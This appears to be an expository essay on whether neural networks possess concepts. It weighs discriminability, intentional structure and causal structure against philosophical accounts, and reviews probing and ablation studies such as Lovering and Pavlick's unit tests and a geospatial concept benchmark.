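# Discriminability, Intentional Structure and Causal Structure as Tests of Concept Possession in Neural Networks

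## What it means to have a concept, and what a test could show

A concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that skunks smell uses a concept of skunks and a concept of smelling, and can reuse both in other thoughts. Psychologists appeal to concepts to explain how people categorise things, draw inferences, remember and learn. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, their survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat this much as agreed but much else as disputed, including what kind of thing a concept is. By convention, capitals mark a concept, so SKUNK refers to the concept of skunks.

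Researchers who look inside artificial neural networks also talk of concepts, and often report that a network "has the concept" of a dog, a bridge or addition. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs fit a body of data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a view that much of the machine-learning community seems to share: people rely on concepts to classify pictures or write sentences, and networks now do these tasks so well because they develop the right concepts. The paper questions this view and raises the possibility that networks merely estimate conditional densities, that is, how probable each output is given an input. *From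 Found to Designed* (2026) says that language models appear to encode rich concept-like structure, but that the pieces researchers have recovered fall far short of human concepts.

Three properties that philosophers and psychologists associate with having a concept might help settle whether a neural network has one. Discriminability is how well a system separates instances of the concept from everything else, including instances of similar concepts. Intentional structure covers what a representation is about and how it presents that thing. Causal structure covers the representation's causes and effects inside the system, and the information about causes and effects that the concept contains.

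### Representations, abilities and conceptions

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, something physical in the thinker that stands for something else, roughly as a word does. Margolis and Laurence give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs consist of reusable parts such as DAVE and TALLER, a physical process can produce the new belief from the old ones by operating on those parts. Reusable parts would also explain how a finite brain can produce an unlimited number of different thoughts.

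Other philosophers, many of them sceptics about mental representation in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein, think a concept is an ability. To have CAT, on this view, might be to be able to discriminate cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Michael Dummett argued that an inner representation explains nothing, because it is one more item whose meaning needs explaining. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess computer: it can make good sense to say that the machine thinks it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. Defenders of representations reply that abilities need explaining too, and that the ability view has little to offer on how thoughts combine or how one leads to another. (Some philosophers identify concepts with neither, and take them to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express.)

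If CAT is an ability, a test only has to show that a system sorts cats correctly and draws the right inferences, whatever goes on inside it. If CAT is a representation, the same performance is only evidence that the system has the concept, and the chess computer example shows that such evidence is limited.

Even people who favour representations use "concept" in two ways. Psychologists have often used it for the information a person draws on to categorise and reason about something. For skunks, this might include black fur, white stripes, the smell and perhaps a cartoon character. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls that information a conception. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) reserves "concept" for the representation itself, which refers to skunks and can be used in successive deliberate thoughts. In *Concepts at the Interface*, a book from the same year, he compares a concept to a key that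 unlocks a store of information. A zoologist and a six-year-old can disagree about skunks despite having very different conceptions of them, because both have the concept SKUNK.

Shea separates the two partly because of experimental results. Psychologists looked for a single body of information that people use whenever they think about a category, and didn't find one. People use typical features on one occasion, remembered examples on another and beliefs about causes on a third. A language model that produces many pages of true sentences about skunks gives plenty of evidence of a rich conception, or something like one. But more true sentences won't settle whether a single reusable representation gives the model access to all that information.

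In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans set out a well-known requirement on the reuse of concepts, the generality constraint. To satisfy it, a thinker must be able to recombine its concepts into any thought of the appropriate form. Someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji, and that *a* loves *b* for any individuals *a* and *b* of whom they have concepts. Someone who can think "this skunk is asleep" and "that cat is hungry" must also be able to think "this skunk is hungry". A detector that only responds to skunks fails the constraint. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one, so anyone who builds a test on the constraint has to decide how many missing combinations to tolerate.

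### Extension, reference and intension

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of SKUNK is the set of all skunks.

Reference is the relation between a representation and what it stands for. URSULA VON DER LEYEN, one of Shea's examples, refers to a single politician, while SKUNK refers to a kind of animal whose members make up the concept's extension. A person's sorting habits can't fix reference, because if they did, no one could misclassify a vegetable as a fruit (Blouw, 2011, *A Dynamic Account of the Structure of Concepts*).

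A concept's intension is what distinguishes it from other concepts with the same actual extension. The stock example, found in Bealer's *Intensional entities*, is the pair CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, the two concepts have the same extension, yet they plainly differ. One formal account treats an intension as a function from possible situations to extensions. Let *H*(*w*) be the set of creatures with hearts in situation *w*, and *K*(*w*) the set of creatures with kidneys in *w*. *H* and *K* return the same set in the actual situation, but they are different functions because they return different sets in a situation where some creature has a heart and no kidney. A known weakness of this account is that it counts two concepts as one if they apply to the same things in every possible situation, while most philosophers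 think such concepts can still differ.

Carnap (1955) argued in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* that a linguist can observe an intension. He imagined a linguist trying to find out whether a German speaker, Karl, uses "Pferd" to mean "horse" or "horse or unicorn". No actual animal can settle the question, since there are no unicorns, but the linguist can describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether he would apply the word to a thing like that. Carnap was answering W. V. Quine, who held that a dictionary-maker could be right or wrong only about a word's extension. If Karl's reply can count against one of the two dictionary entries, a dictionary-maker can also be right or wrong about the word's intension.

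Carnap then replaced Karl with a robot, anticipating the present debate rather closely. An investigator can test the robot's use of a word in two ways. The first is to present objects and descriptions and record whether the robot affirms, denies or abstains. The second, which Carnap called structure analysis, is to study the robot's blueprint and calculate how it would respond to any input, including one about unicorns. Similarly, one can find out how fast a car accelerates by driving it or by examining the engine. Carnap thought structure analysis was more powerful where it is available, because it can give a general answer instead of a list of cases. Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, has since applied the first method to a language model by giving it a definition and a description of an individual and asking whether the individual falls under the concept.

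### What a network offers for inspection

Engineers can read every connection strength in a neural network, but no one can reason from a list of billions of numbers. To analyze the network's structure, researchers have had to develop tools that turn those numbers into a description people can use.

These tests use activations, the numerical states of a network's units as it processes an input. Activations change with the input. The units form layers, and each layer transforms the activations of earlier layers. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a single point in a space with one dimension per unit.

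Neurons, the individual units of a network, mostly don't stand for one thing each. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and the usual explanation is that networks represent more things than they have neurons by spreading each thing across many neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) recounts an attempt by Bills and colleagues to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 described what each neuron responded to, and a model given that description and a sample of text then predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each piece of the text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the low scores may be due to poor descriptions rather than the neurons themselves, and the scoring method can't separate the two.

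Researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or sometimes single units, that they link to a property of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word is ambiguous. Sometimes it means the thing inside the network (philosophers call this the vehicle of a representation), and sometimes the property in the world that the thing represents (its content). A "skunk feature" could be a direction in a layer or a white stripe on an animal. When discussing networks, it is best to use "feature" only for the direction.

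A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. To build one for skunks, they collect activations from inputs with and without skunks and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it also succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about skunks. But the network may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

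Interventions address that gap. A researcher changes some activations, by erasing them, copying in values from another input or pushing them along a chosen direction, and then observes the effects downstream. If erasing the skunk direction makes the network's answers about skunks worse but doesn't affect its answers about badgers, the network was probably using that direction.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to pick a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing. The results are mixed. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which the number of features depends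 on the experimenter's settings. SKUNK might come out as one feature or as several, with no principled way to choose. They suspect that it is a mistake to search for the one true set of features, and that different ways of dividing up a network suit different purposes.

None of these tools guarantees that what it finds is a concept in Shea's sense. Machine-learning papers use weaker definitions. For Feldhus and Kopf, a concept is a human-intelligible description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete latent variable, which is a hidden quantity, such as tense or sentiment, that has a fixed number of possible values and helps to generate a text. On this second definition, SKUNK would be a variable with two values, one for texts about skunks and one for all others. Both definitions are workable for their purposes,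 but neither requires that the network can recombine anything or get anything wrong.

### The three properties in one example

Suppose researchers study a network that processes pictures and text. They find a direction in one layer along which activations rise when the input concerns skunks, and they claim that the network has the concept SKUNK.

Discriminability requires that activations for the concept of a skunk rise for skunks and stay low for other things. This is easy when the other things are teapots and harder when they are badgers or black-and-white cats. Psychologists care about discriminability because most of their data come from categorisation. A theory of concepts should explain why people can sort birds from other animals, and why they are slower and less accurate with a penguin than with a robin.

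A network can sort inputs well while relying on the wrong features. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers who hold them. The skunk direction might respond to skunks, to striped black-and-white animals, or to anything skunk-shaped. Intentional structure concerns which of these the direction is about. The term comes from "intentionality", philosophers' word for the mind's directedness on things. It has little to do with intending, and it differs from "intensional" with an s. What the direction is about determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the activations rise for a black cat with a white stripe painted on it. The network has misrepresented the cat if the direction is about skunks, but not if it is about striped animals. Philosophers care about this property because a thought can be true or false only if its parts stand for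 something definite.

Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, divides intentionality into directedness and what John Searle called aspectual shape, the way the mind apprehends whatever it is directed on. A pain in the ankle presents the ankle as an ankle, not as an arrangement of tendon, bone and muscle, although the ankle is one. A thinker might think of the same animals as skunks or as the creatures that sprayed the dog, without realising that these are the same. A test that establishes what the direction is about has therefore not established how the direction presents that thing.

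Causal structure also has two sides. One is the causal role of the skunk direction, meaning which inputs raise activations along it and what that rise changes in later layers and in the output. Causal role matters on the representational view, which holds that thinking consists of representations causing one another. The other side is causal content, the information a concept includes about causes and effects among the features of its instances, where "features" has its everyday sense of fur and stripes. The psychologist Frank Keil found that children reliably say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even after it has acquired the look and behaviour of a cat. They seem to assume that being a skunk involves something that causes the stripes and doesn't change when the stripes do. Psychologists include causal content in their accounts of concepts because it explains inferences that a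 list of typical properties would get wrong.

A network could have either intentional or causal structure without the other. The direction that researchers labelled "skunk" might drive every output about skunks in a network that contains nothing about why skunks have stripes. Or a language model might always give the same answer as the children in Keil's study, even though its "skunk" direction plays no part in producing that answer.

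Shea thinks we should sharply separate the philosopher's question of what a concept refers to from the psychologist's question of how people categorise and infer. Scholars once hoped that definitions would answer both. If SKUNK had a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, the list would determine which animals are skunks, and people would consult it when sorting animals. But very few concepts turned out to have satisfactory definitions. A network could therefore do well by the psychologist's standard and badly by the philosopher's, and it would be odd to treat only one of these results as showing whether it really has the concept.

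### Tests and exact definitions

A test for a concept combines a measurable condition with a claim about what passing or failing shows. A system that fails a necessary condition lacks the concept, and one that meets a sufficient condition has it. Often the condition is only indicative, so meeting it makes possession more likely but doesn't prove it. People who disagree about whether a network has a concept often agree on the measurement but not on which of these claims it supports.

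Evans offered the generality constraint as a necessary condition for having a concept. If concepts are representations that can figure in deliberate thought, as Shea describes them, the ability to sort examples is unlikely to be sufficient. English speakers hear a sharp categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but Shea notes that they can do so without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. A successful probe is therefore at most evidence that a network has a concept.

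How much a test shows also depends on who or what is taking it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why a teacher can trust a short exam. If a student can define a haiku accurately, we conclude that she understands what a haiku is, although she could in theory have misunderstood it in countless ways that the exam would miss. We can conclude this because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways, and a short exam is good enough if each of these misunderstandings leads to at least one wrong answer. A language model that misunderstands a concept in a way no human does may pass the same exam. Researchers who borrow a test from psychology therefore need to check again what it is evidence of.

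There is also no agreed list of conditions to test for. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) takes its criteria from five that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, but other starting points are possible. Whichever conditions researchers pick, "is about skunks" is too vague to measure, so they have to replace it with a more exact notion.

Carnap called that kind of replacement explication. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap lists his four criteria for judging the result. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to preserve many of its intended uses. It should be exact, ideally part of a clear formal framework. It should be fruitful, so that people can use it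 to state laws or connect it to successful theories. Among candidates that meet these three criteria equally well, the simplest is best. Fruitfulness can outweigh similarity. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists found a concept that excluded them more fruitful. Exactness often involves numbers, as when "warm" was replaced by "warmer than" and then by a temperature in degrees.

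Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because someone with a philosophical problem about an ordinary notion gets an answer about a different, tidier one. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when the language improves. Strawson's worry has some force for concept possession. A paper can define "has SKUNK" as 95 per cent accuracy on a set of photographs, which is exact and simple but misses nearly everything that made the question interesting. That definition fails the criterion of similarity to the ordinary notion. Explication also need not give a single correct answer, since two exact notions can replace the same vague one for different purposes.

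Carnap's own work on evidence is a good example. He distinguished two meanings of the claim that data "confirm" a hypothesis. Evidence *E* absolutely confirms hypothesis *H* if the probability of *H* given *E*, *P*(*H* | *E*), exceeds some threshold. *E* incrementally confirms *H* if *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than the prior probability *P*(*H*). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 5 per cent confirms it incrementally but leaves it very unlikely. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these assumptions were true of absolute confirmation and others of incremental confirmation. "Causal structure" can cause the same confusion, because it can mean either causal role or causal content. An experiment that erases the skunk direction and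 observes the output measures causal role. A researcher who reports the result as evidence that the network grasps what makes a skunk a skunk is making a claim about causal content, which the experiment did not measure.

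## Properties of concepts that have already been turned into tests

In 1998 Jerry Fodor set out five conditions that he thought any theory of concepts had to meet. Other researchers have since turned most of these conditions into tests and run them on neural networks. Their work is an example of how to derive pass-or-fail tests from a philosopher's account of concepts.

### Fodor's five conditions

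Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, a critical review of Fodor's book, list the conditions, which amount to the following:

- Concepts are particular items in the mind that act as causes and effects of other mental events.
- Concepts apply to things in the world. CAT applies to cats, so someone who takes a cat for a meatloaf has made a mistake.
- Concepts combine into thoughts and into more complex concepts, which get their content from their parts.
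- People learn many of their concepts.
- Concepts are public, in the sense that many people have the same ones.

The condition about causes and effects comes from the representational view of the mind. Stainton and Viger, who also reviewed the book, describe this view as background that Fodor assumes. Anyone who thinks concepts are abilities has little reason to accept the condition.

Publicity, the requirement that different people can share a concept, limits what a test may demand. Fodor thought that he and Einstein both had the concept TRIANGLE, although Einstein knew far more mathematics. If an experimental procedure distinguished Fodor's concept DOG from Aristotle's, Fodor would take that as a strong reason to doubt that the procedure measured concept possession. A quiz on dog biology would fail this standard.

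In Fodor's own theory of what makes a concept the concept it is, DOG is about dogs because a law of nature connects the concept to dogs, and most concepts have no internal structure. Keil and Wilson reject this theory and argue that it doesn't satisfy Fodor's own conditions. But one can accept the conditions without the theory, as the people who built tests on them roughly did.

### Four tests for a network

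Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick published their tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). In programming, a unit test is a short check that one part of a program meets its specification. Lovering and Pavlick skipped the condition about learning, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. They merged the conditions about applying to the world and being public into one test, and split the condition about combination into two.

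The tests rely on four functions. `encode` turns an input *x*, such as a picture, into an internal representation *z*, and `predict` turns *z* into a label. Any system that names pictures has to do both. `has_concept` and `ablate` exist only for testing. `has_concept(z, c)` is true if *z* encodes the concept *c*, and `ablate(z, c)` removes from *z* whatever encodes *c*. The experimenters supply `gt_label(x)`, which is the correct name for *x*, and the constituents of each name, which are the simpler concepts that define it, as WATER and SOLID define ICE.

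| Test | Condition behind it | A system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | Concepts apply to the world and are public | `predict(encode(x))` equals `gt_label(x)` |
| `is_token_of_type` | Concepts combine | `has_concept(encode(x), c)` is true for every constituent *c* of the correct label |
| `is_modular` | Concepts combine | once `ablate` has removed constituent *y*, `has_concept` is false for *y* and still true for every other constituent |
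| `is_causal` | Concepts are causes and effects | `predict(ablate(encode(x), c))` is at chance if *c* is a constituent of the correct label, and otherwise does as well as before |

`is_token_of_type` is based on an argument by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" expresses the same concept both times, not just a similar one. Lovering and Pavlick therefore require that one fixed detector find a concept wherever it occurs. `is_modular` concerns the slots that concepts fill in thoughts. If JOHN can go into any number of thoughts, it should be possible to take JOHN out of "John loves Mary" and leave the rest of the thought intact.

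`is_grounded` is weaker than its name suggests because it checks only the output. Fodor's condition concerns the concept inside the system, and a network could name every picture correctly without any internal concept that tracks the right things. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge this possibility and rely on `is_causal` to rule it out. If the internal concepts cause the labels, and the labels track the world, the internal concepts must track the world. A network that passes `is_grounded` but fails `is_causal` may therefore still lack grounded internal concepts.

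### Daxes and blicks

Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of simple shapes. Each picture had one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). These eight atomic concepts gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a nonsense name and 1,000 training pictures. For example, a "dax" consisted of ovals with clean strokes in a horizontal layout, and a "blick" was the same except that it had rectangles instead of ovals.

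The experiment used five image networks. Three were pretrained on large collections of photographs with category labels or captions, and two started from random values and learned only from the nonsense classes. Both `predict` and `has_concept` were linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. So in this experiment, a representation "has" OVAL if a linear probe can learn to pick out ovals from it.

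For `ablate` they used a method called iterative nullspace projection. In the simplest case, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate clean strokes from fuzzy ones. The classifier's weights form a direction **w** in the space of activations. If **w** has length 1, the method replaces each representation **z** with

**z′** = **z** − (**w** · **z**) **w**

Here **w** · **z** measures how far **z** extends along **w**. After the subtraction, **w** · **z′** is zero for every picture, so that classifier can no longer distinguish between them. Other directions may still carry information about strokes, so one can train a new classifier on **z′** and repeat the process. Lovering and Pavlick report results after one round, which removes the most prominent direction.

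The networks named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly in the `is_grounded` test. Lovering and Pavlick then made the test harder by making each class appear more often in one colour during training. Even when 99 per cent of the daxes in training were red, the pretrained networks correctly named about 75 per cent of new pictures in which colour was no longer linked to class. Random guessing would score 5.6 per cent. The networks trained from scratch did worse, which suggests that pretraining had given the others some bias towards shape over colour.

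People did worse on the task than the networks. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 online workers three examples of each class and asked them to name new pictures, and the majority answer matched the official label only 63 per cent of the time. Many couldn't see the difference between clean and fuzzy edges. As `is_grounded` is defined, these people failed it. Lovering and Pavlick reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat, and that their standard is an idealised human with perfect eyesight. That seems reasonable, but it casts doubt on whether passing `is_grounded` is necessary for having a concept, since a system can fail it because of poor eyesight.

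The test for `is_token_of_type` was whether a detector trained in one setting works in another. In the hard version, the probe for layout was trained on a single "slice", three classes that differed in layout but shared the same shape and stroke. For example, it might be trained on horizontal, vertical and ring arrangements of clean ovals, then tested on the layouts of rectangles. Accuracy on such unseen classes was about 75 per cent, well above chance (33 per cent for layout and shape, 50 per cent for stroke). It was higher when the probe was trained on all the slices but one, and it exceeded 99 per cent on classes in the training set. Fodor's conditions don't specify how many examples a detector may need, so it is hard to say whether 75 per cent counts against the networks.

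The results on `is_modular` were also mostly good. After the experimenters removed layout, probes could no longer detect it but could usually still detect shape and stroke. Lovering and Pavlick used 75 per cent accuracy as the threshold for "still detect" and admit that the figure is arbitrary. In the one-slice version, removing one constituent sometimes damaged the others. If OVAL can't be separated from VERTICAL, it is hard to explain how the same OVAL could combine with any layout. The survival of the other constituents is more informative than the loss of the removed one, because the removal method deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses, and it would be surprising if a similar classifier still worked afterwards.

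### Why every network failed `is_causal`

When the experimenters removed layout from the representation of a dax, the network should have lost its ability to tell a dax from its vertical counterpart but still been able to tell it from a blick. None of the five networks behaved this way. `predict` still got the layout right far more often than chance after the removal. More rounds of removal didn't help, because they lowered accuracy for all the concepts, including those the experimenters had meant to leave alone.

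So `has_concept` could no longer detect the layout, but `predict` could still use it. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the two functions use different parts of the representation. The network might represent OVAL, HORIZONTAL and DAX as separate symbols at the same time, with `predict` reading only DAX. Whether Fodor could accept this depends on whether the network also represents OVAL whenever it represents DAX, which the experiment didn't establish.

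The other possibility is that the removal failed. Nullspace projection only removes information that a linear classifier can use, and one round removes only the most prominent part of that. Lovering and Pavlick also intervened only on the network's final representation. They say they cannot tell a flawed representation from a flawed removal, and that newer intervention methods might give a different answer. Their verdicts apply to the whole system, including the test functions, so a network could fail today and pass next year with the same weights because someone had written a better `ablate`. A test result can reasonably depend on the tools available, but it would be odd if whether a network has a concept depended on them too.

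They followed up one explanation, that the network might represent OVAL and HORIZONTAL in early layers, combine them into DAX later, and use only DAX at the end. If so, the constituents should become detectable before the classes do, and they did. The error rates also fitted this explanation fairly well. At most layers, a classifier trained to name the class was about as accurate as one would expect from combining the separate probes for layout, shape and stroke.

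If a network labels a dax as a blick because it misclassifies the ovals as rectangles, the shape probe and the class label should be wrong on the same pictures. Lovering and Pavlick tested this with normalised mutual information, a score that is near 1 if one set of answers predicts the other and near 0 if it doesn't. For most of the networks, the score stayed low until the final layer, so the individual errors didn't fit the prediction. They call the result inconclusive, because at a layer that can't distinguish ovals from rectangles, both classifiers may be guessing, and their guesses will disagree even if they depend on the same poor information.

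### Freiesleben's definition

A definition by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben also makes removal part of what it takes to represent a concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he says that a model represents a learned concept *C* in a part *U* of the model if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: *U* becomes active when the model processes instances of *C*.
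- Functional role: removing or manipulating *U* takes away or changes the role of *C* in the model's predictions.

On Freiesleben's definition, for example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. The part can be a single unit, a parameter, a mathematical relation or a combination of several things. Freiesleben means representation in the scientific sense, as when the *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, so his definition doesn't imply that a network has thoughts.

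Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Coactivation requires *U* to respond to instances of *C* but doesn't require it to be inactive otherwise. Suppose a unit is active for every input and the whole network depends on it. It is active during addition, and the network can't add without it, so by this definition it represents addition. By the same reasoning it represents subtraction, skunks and everything else the network handles. Freiesleben obviously doesn't intend this, and the evidence he discusses does count against units that respond to non-instances of *C*, but a usable version of the definition would have to include discriminability.

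Freiesleben used the two conditions to assess the popular claim that single units in image networks stand for human concepts. The best-known evidence comes from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. They had people mark the region of each picture that showed, say, an aeroplane, and compared it with the region to which a unit responded most strongly. The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The best examples they displayed scored only about 30 per cent, and they counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored at least 4 per cent. One network had 37 units that counted as aeroplane detectors.

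The units did little better on functional role. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by around 8 per cent on average, though the loss was 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben doubts that removing all 37 aeroplane units would much impair the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. He thinks networks probably do learn some human concepts, but spread them over many units. That would also help explain the `is_causal` result, because a concept spread over many units is hard to remove completely.

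### A benchmark of spatial concepts

The tests above mostly involve pictures. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) draws on the 2022 tests and applies similar ideas to text. Its benchmark, published in August 2026, covers direction (north, south, east, west), distance (close, far), topology (within, bordering) and combinations such as "west of and far from". The questions concern 506 wards, which are small electoral districts, in English metropolitan areas, and the answers come from a geographical database. The researchers tested eight open language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All eight are small by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what leading models can do.

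The tests measured consistency as well as accuracy. A model is consistent if it correctly answers both a question and its opposite, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. One of the Qwen models answered 49 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly but was consistent on only 0.3 per cent of them. A model that gives nearly every question the same answer would produce this pattern. Llama had the best multiple-choice result, with 72 per cent accuracy and 49 per cent consistency.

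Letting the models reason step by step before answering led to large gains on the yes-or-no questions, where the consistency of the biggest Qwen model, for example, rose from 11 to 41 per cent. Radouane and colleagues describe the method as largely ineffective, but that is true only of the multiple-choice questions, where Llama's accuracy fell from 72 to 51 per cent.

To test abstraction, Radouane and colleagues trained linear probes to identify, from a model's activations, which concept or combination of concepts a question was about. For the Qwen and Llama models, the probes were almost perfect on ordinary held-out questions. They scored 80 to 83 per cent when the test used words absent from the probe's training data, such as "east" and "west" after training on "north" and "south", and about 76 per cent on questions about a different region. For the three Mistral models, accuracy was only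 53 to 58 per cent even on ordinary questions. Radouane and colleagues infer that Mistral's architecture has a limited capacity for abstraction. This inference needs further checks, because the questions contain words like "north" and "border", and a competent language model's activations surely encode which of these words are present. A fault in the probing set-up seems at least as likely.

The compositionality test compared a model's average activation for a compound question, **L**(*q*), with the sum of its average activations for the simpler questions that make it up, **L**(*q*₁) + **L**(*q*₂). It measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Similarity was high for Qwen and Llama and lower for Mistral. Some similarity is expected anyway, because the compound question repeats most of the words in its parts. The researchers also trained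 probes to answer the questions from the activations, and checked whether a probe's score for the right answer to a compound question correlated with the sum of its scores for the parts. On yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.98 or more for Qwen and Llama, and between 0.33 and 0.53 for Mistral.

To test grounding, the researchers put the coordinates, distances and compass bearings into the prompt, together with a definition of "close". A model that can connect the words to the numbers should answer the questions easily, but most models didn't. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed near 50 per cent, and the best average improvement over questions without the numbers was about 2 percentage points. The strongest single result was 67 per cent, for the largest Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about distance, where guessing would score 33 per cent.

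The benchmark counts two wards as close if they are at most 47.76 kilometres apart. The researchers estimated each model's own cutoff from its answers. On yes-or-no questions, seven of the eight models had cutoffs below 32 kilometres, with Llama's at about 17. Llama's accuracy on distance rose from 62 to 70 per cent when its answers were scored against its own cutoff. Many of its "errors" therefore came from using a different cutoff for "close", one that most people would probably prefer to the benchmark's. On multiple-choice questions, however, most of the models' cutoffs moved to within a few kilometres of the benchmark's, presumably because the three options gave them a scale. It is hard to say which of these cutoffs belongs to a model's concept CLOSE, if it has one.

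### Thirteen operations

*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, September 2026) starts from what people and machines do with concepts. Shani identifies thirteen operations that recur in psychology, AI and the study of animal minds, but doesn't claim that the list is complete. Most of the operations have a signature, which specifies the kinds of thing the operation takes as input and gives as output. In the table, *X* stands for instances, *C* for concepts and *R* for relations. Other letters are explained where they occur.

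| Operation | Signature | Example with ZEBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | *X*ⁿ → *C* | extracting the stripes that many zebras share |
| Analogy | *C*₁ × *C*₂ → *R* | horse is to zebra as dog is to wolf |
| Categorisation | *X* → *C* | assigning a new animal at the zoo to ZEBRA |
| Communication | *C* × *A* → *C* (*A*: agents) | "zebra" evokes the same concept in a listener |
| Composition | *C*ⁿ × *R* → *C* | combining HORSE and STRIPES |
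| Discrimination | *X* × *C* × *C* → {0, 1} | telling a zebra from a horse |
| Generalisation | *C* × *X*ₙₑw → {0, 1} | applying ZEBRA to an unfamiliar subspecies |
| Grounding | *C* × *E* → [0, 1] (*E*: experience or the world) | connecting ZEBRA to the sight and smell of zebras |
| Inference | *K* → *K* (*K*: knowledge) | concluding that this zebra eats plants |
| Learning | *D* → *C* (*D*: data) | acquiring ZEBRA from picture books |
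| Similarity | *C* × *C* → [0, 1] | judging zebras closer to horses than to giraffes |
| Revision | *C* × *E* → *C* (*E*: evidence) | learning that the striped okapi is not a zebra |

The remaining operation is contextualisation, in which the surroundings change how a concept applies, as in "zebra crossing".

Discrimination takes an instance and two concepts, whereas `has_concept` takes a representation and one concept. The second concept matters because, as Shani points out, a system can categorise broadly without discriminating finely. But the signature alone does not define discrimination, since a function that always returns 1 can have the same signature and discriminate nothing. A test must also specify which answers are correct, and for which pairs of concepts.

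Shani then compares ten mathematical frameworks, including geometry, probability, logic and category theory, and asks which of the thirteen operations each supports without extra machinery. None supports them all. Geometry handles similarity easily, since similar concepts can lie close together, but it has no built-in account of inference. Logic handles inference easily but has no built-in account of similarity. Shani stresses that the ratings reflect what each framework does naturally rather than what it can be made to do.

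Some frameworks capture part of grounding, revision and discrimination but lack a standard of correctness for them. Grounding is among the hardest properties to capture. Only probability gets the top rating for it, because a probabilistic model can link hidden variables to observations. Information theory can measure how strongly a representation and a thing in the world vary together, but Shani notes that statistical dependence alone does not establish that one refers to the other. Revision is also hard to capture. Graphs and algebra can describe a concept before and after a change, but they don't determine when evidence should trigger a change or which change would be right. Even for discrimination, several frameworks can register that two things differ but give no criterion for which differences are relevant.

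In a trial with human data, Shani had nine of the frameworks sort the same everyday items into categories. Agreement with people ranged from 25 to 83 per cent, but these figures don't rank the methods, because some had learned from the human categories and others hadn't. The methods disagreed most about "crowbar", which people classed as a carpenter's tool. Four methods that used the same language-model activations put it among birds. The model apparently built its representation of "crowbar" largely from "crow", and nine of the word's ten nearest neighbours were birds. Because the four methods shared a source of error, their agreement doesn't amount to four pieces of evidence, and the same caution applies when several probes on the same activations agree.

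### What the tests leave out

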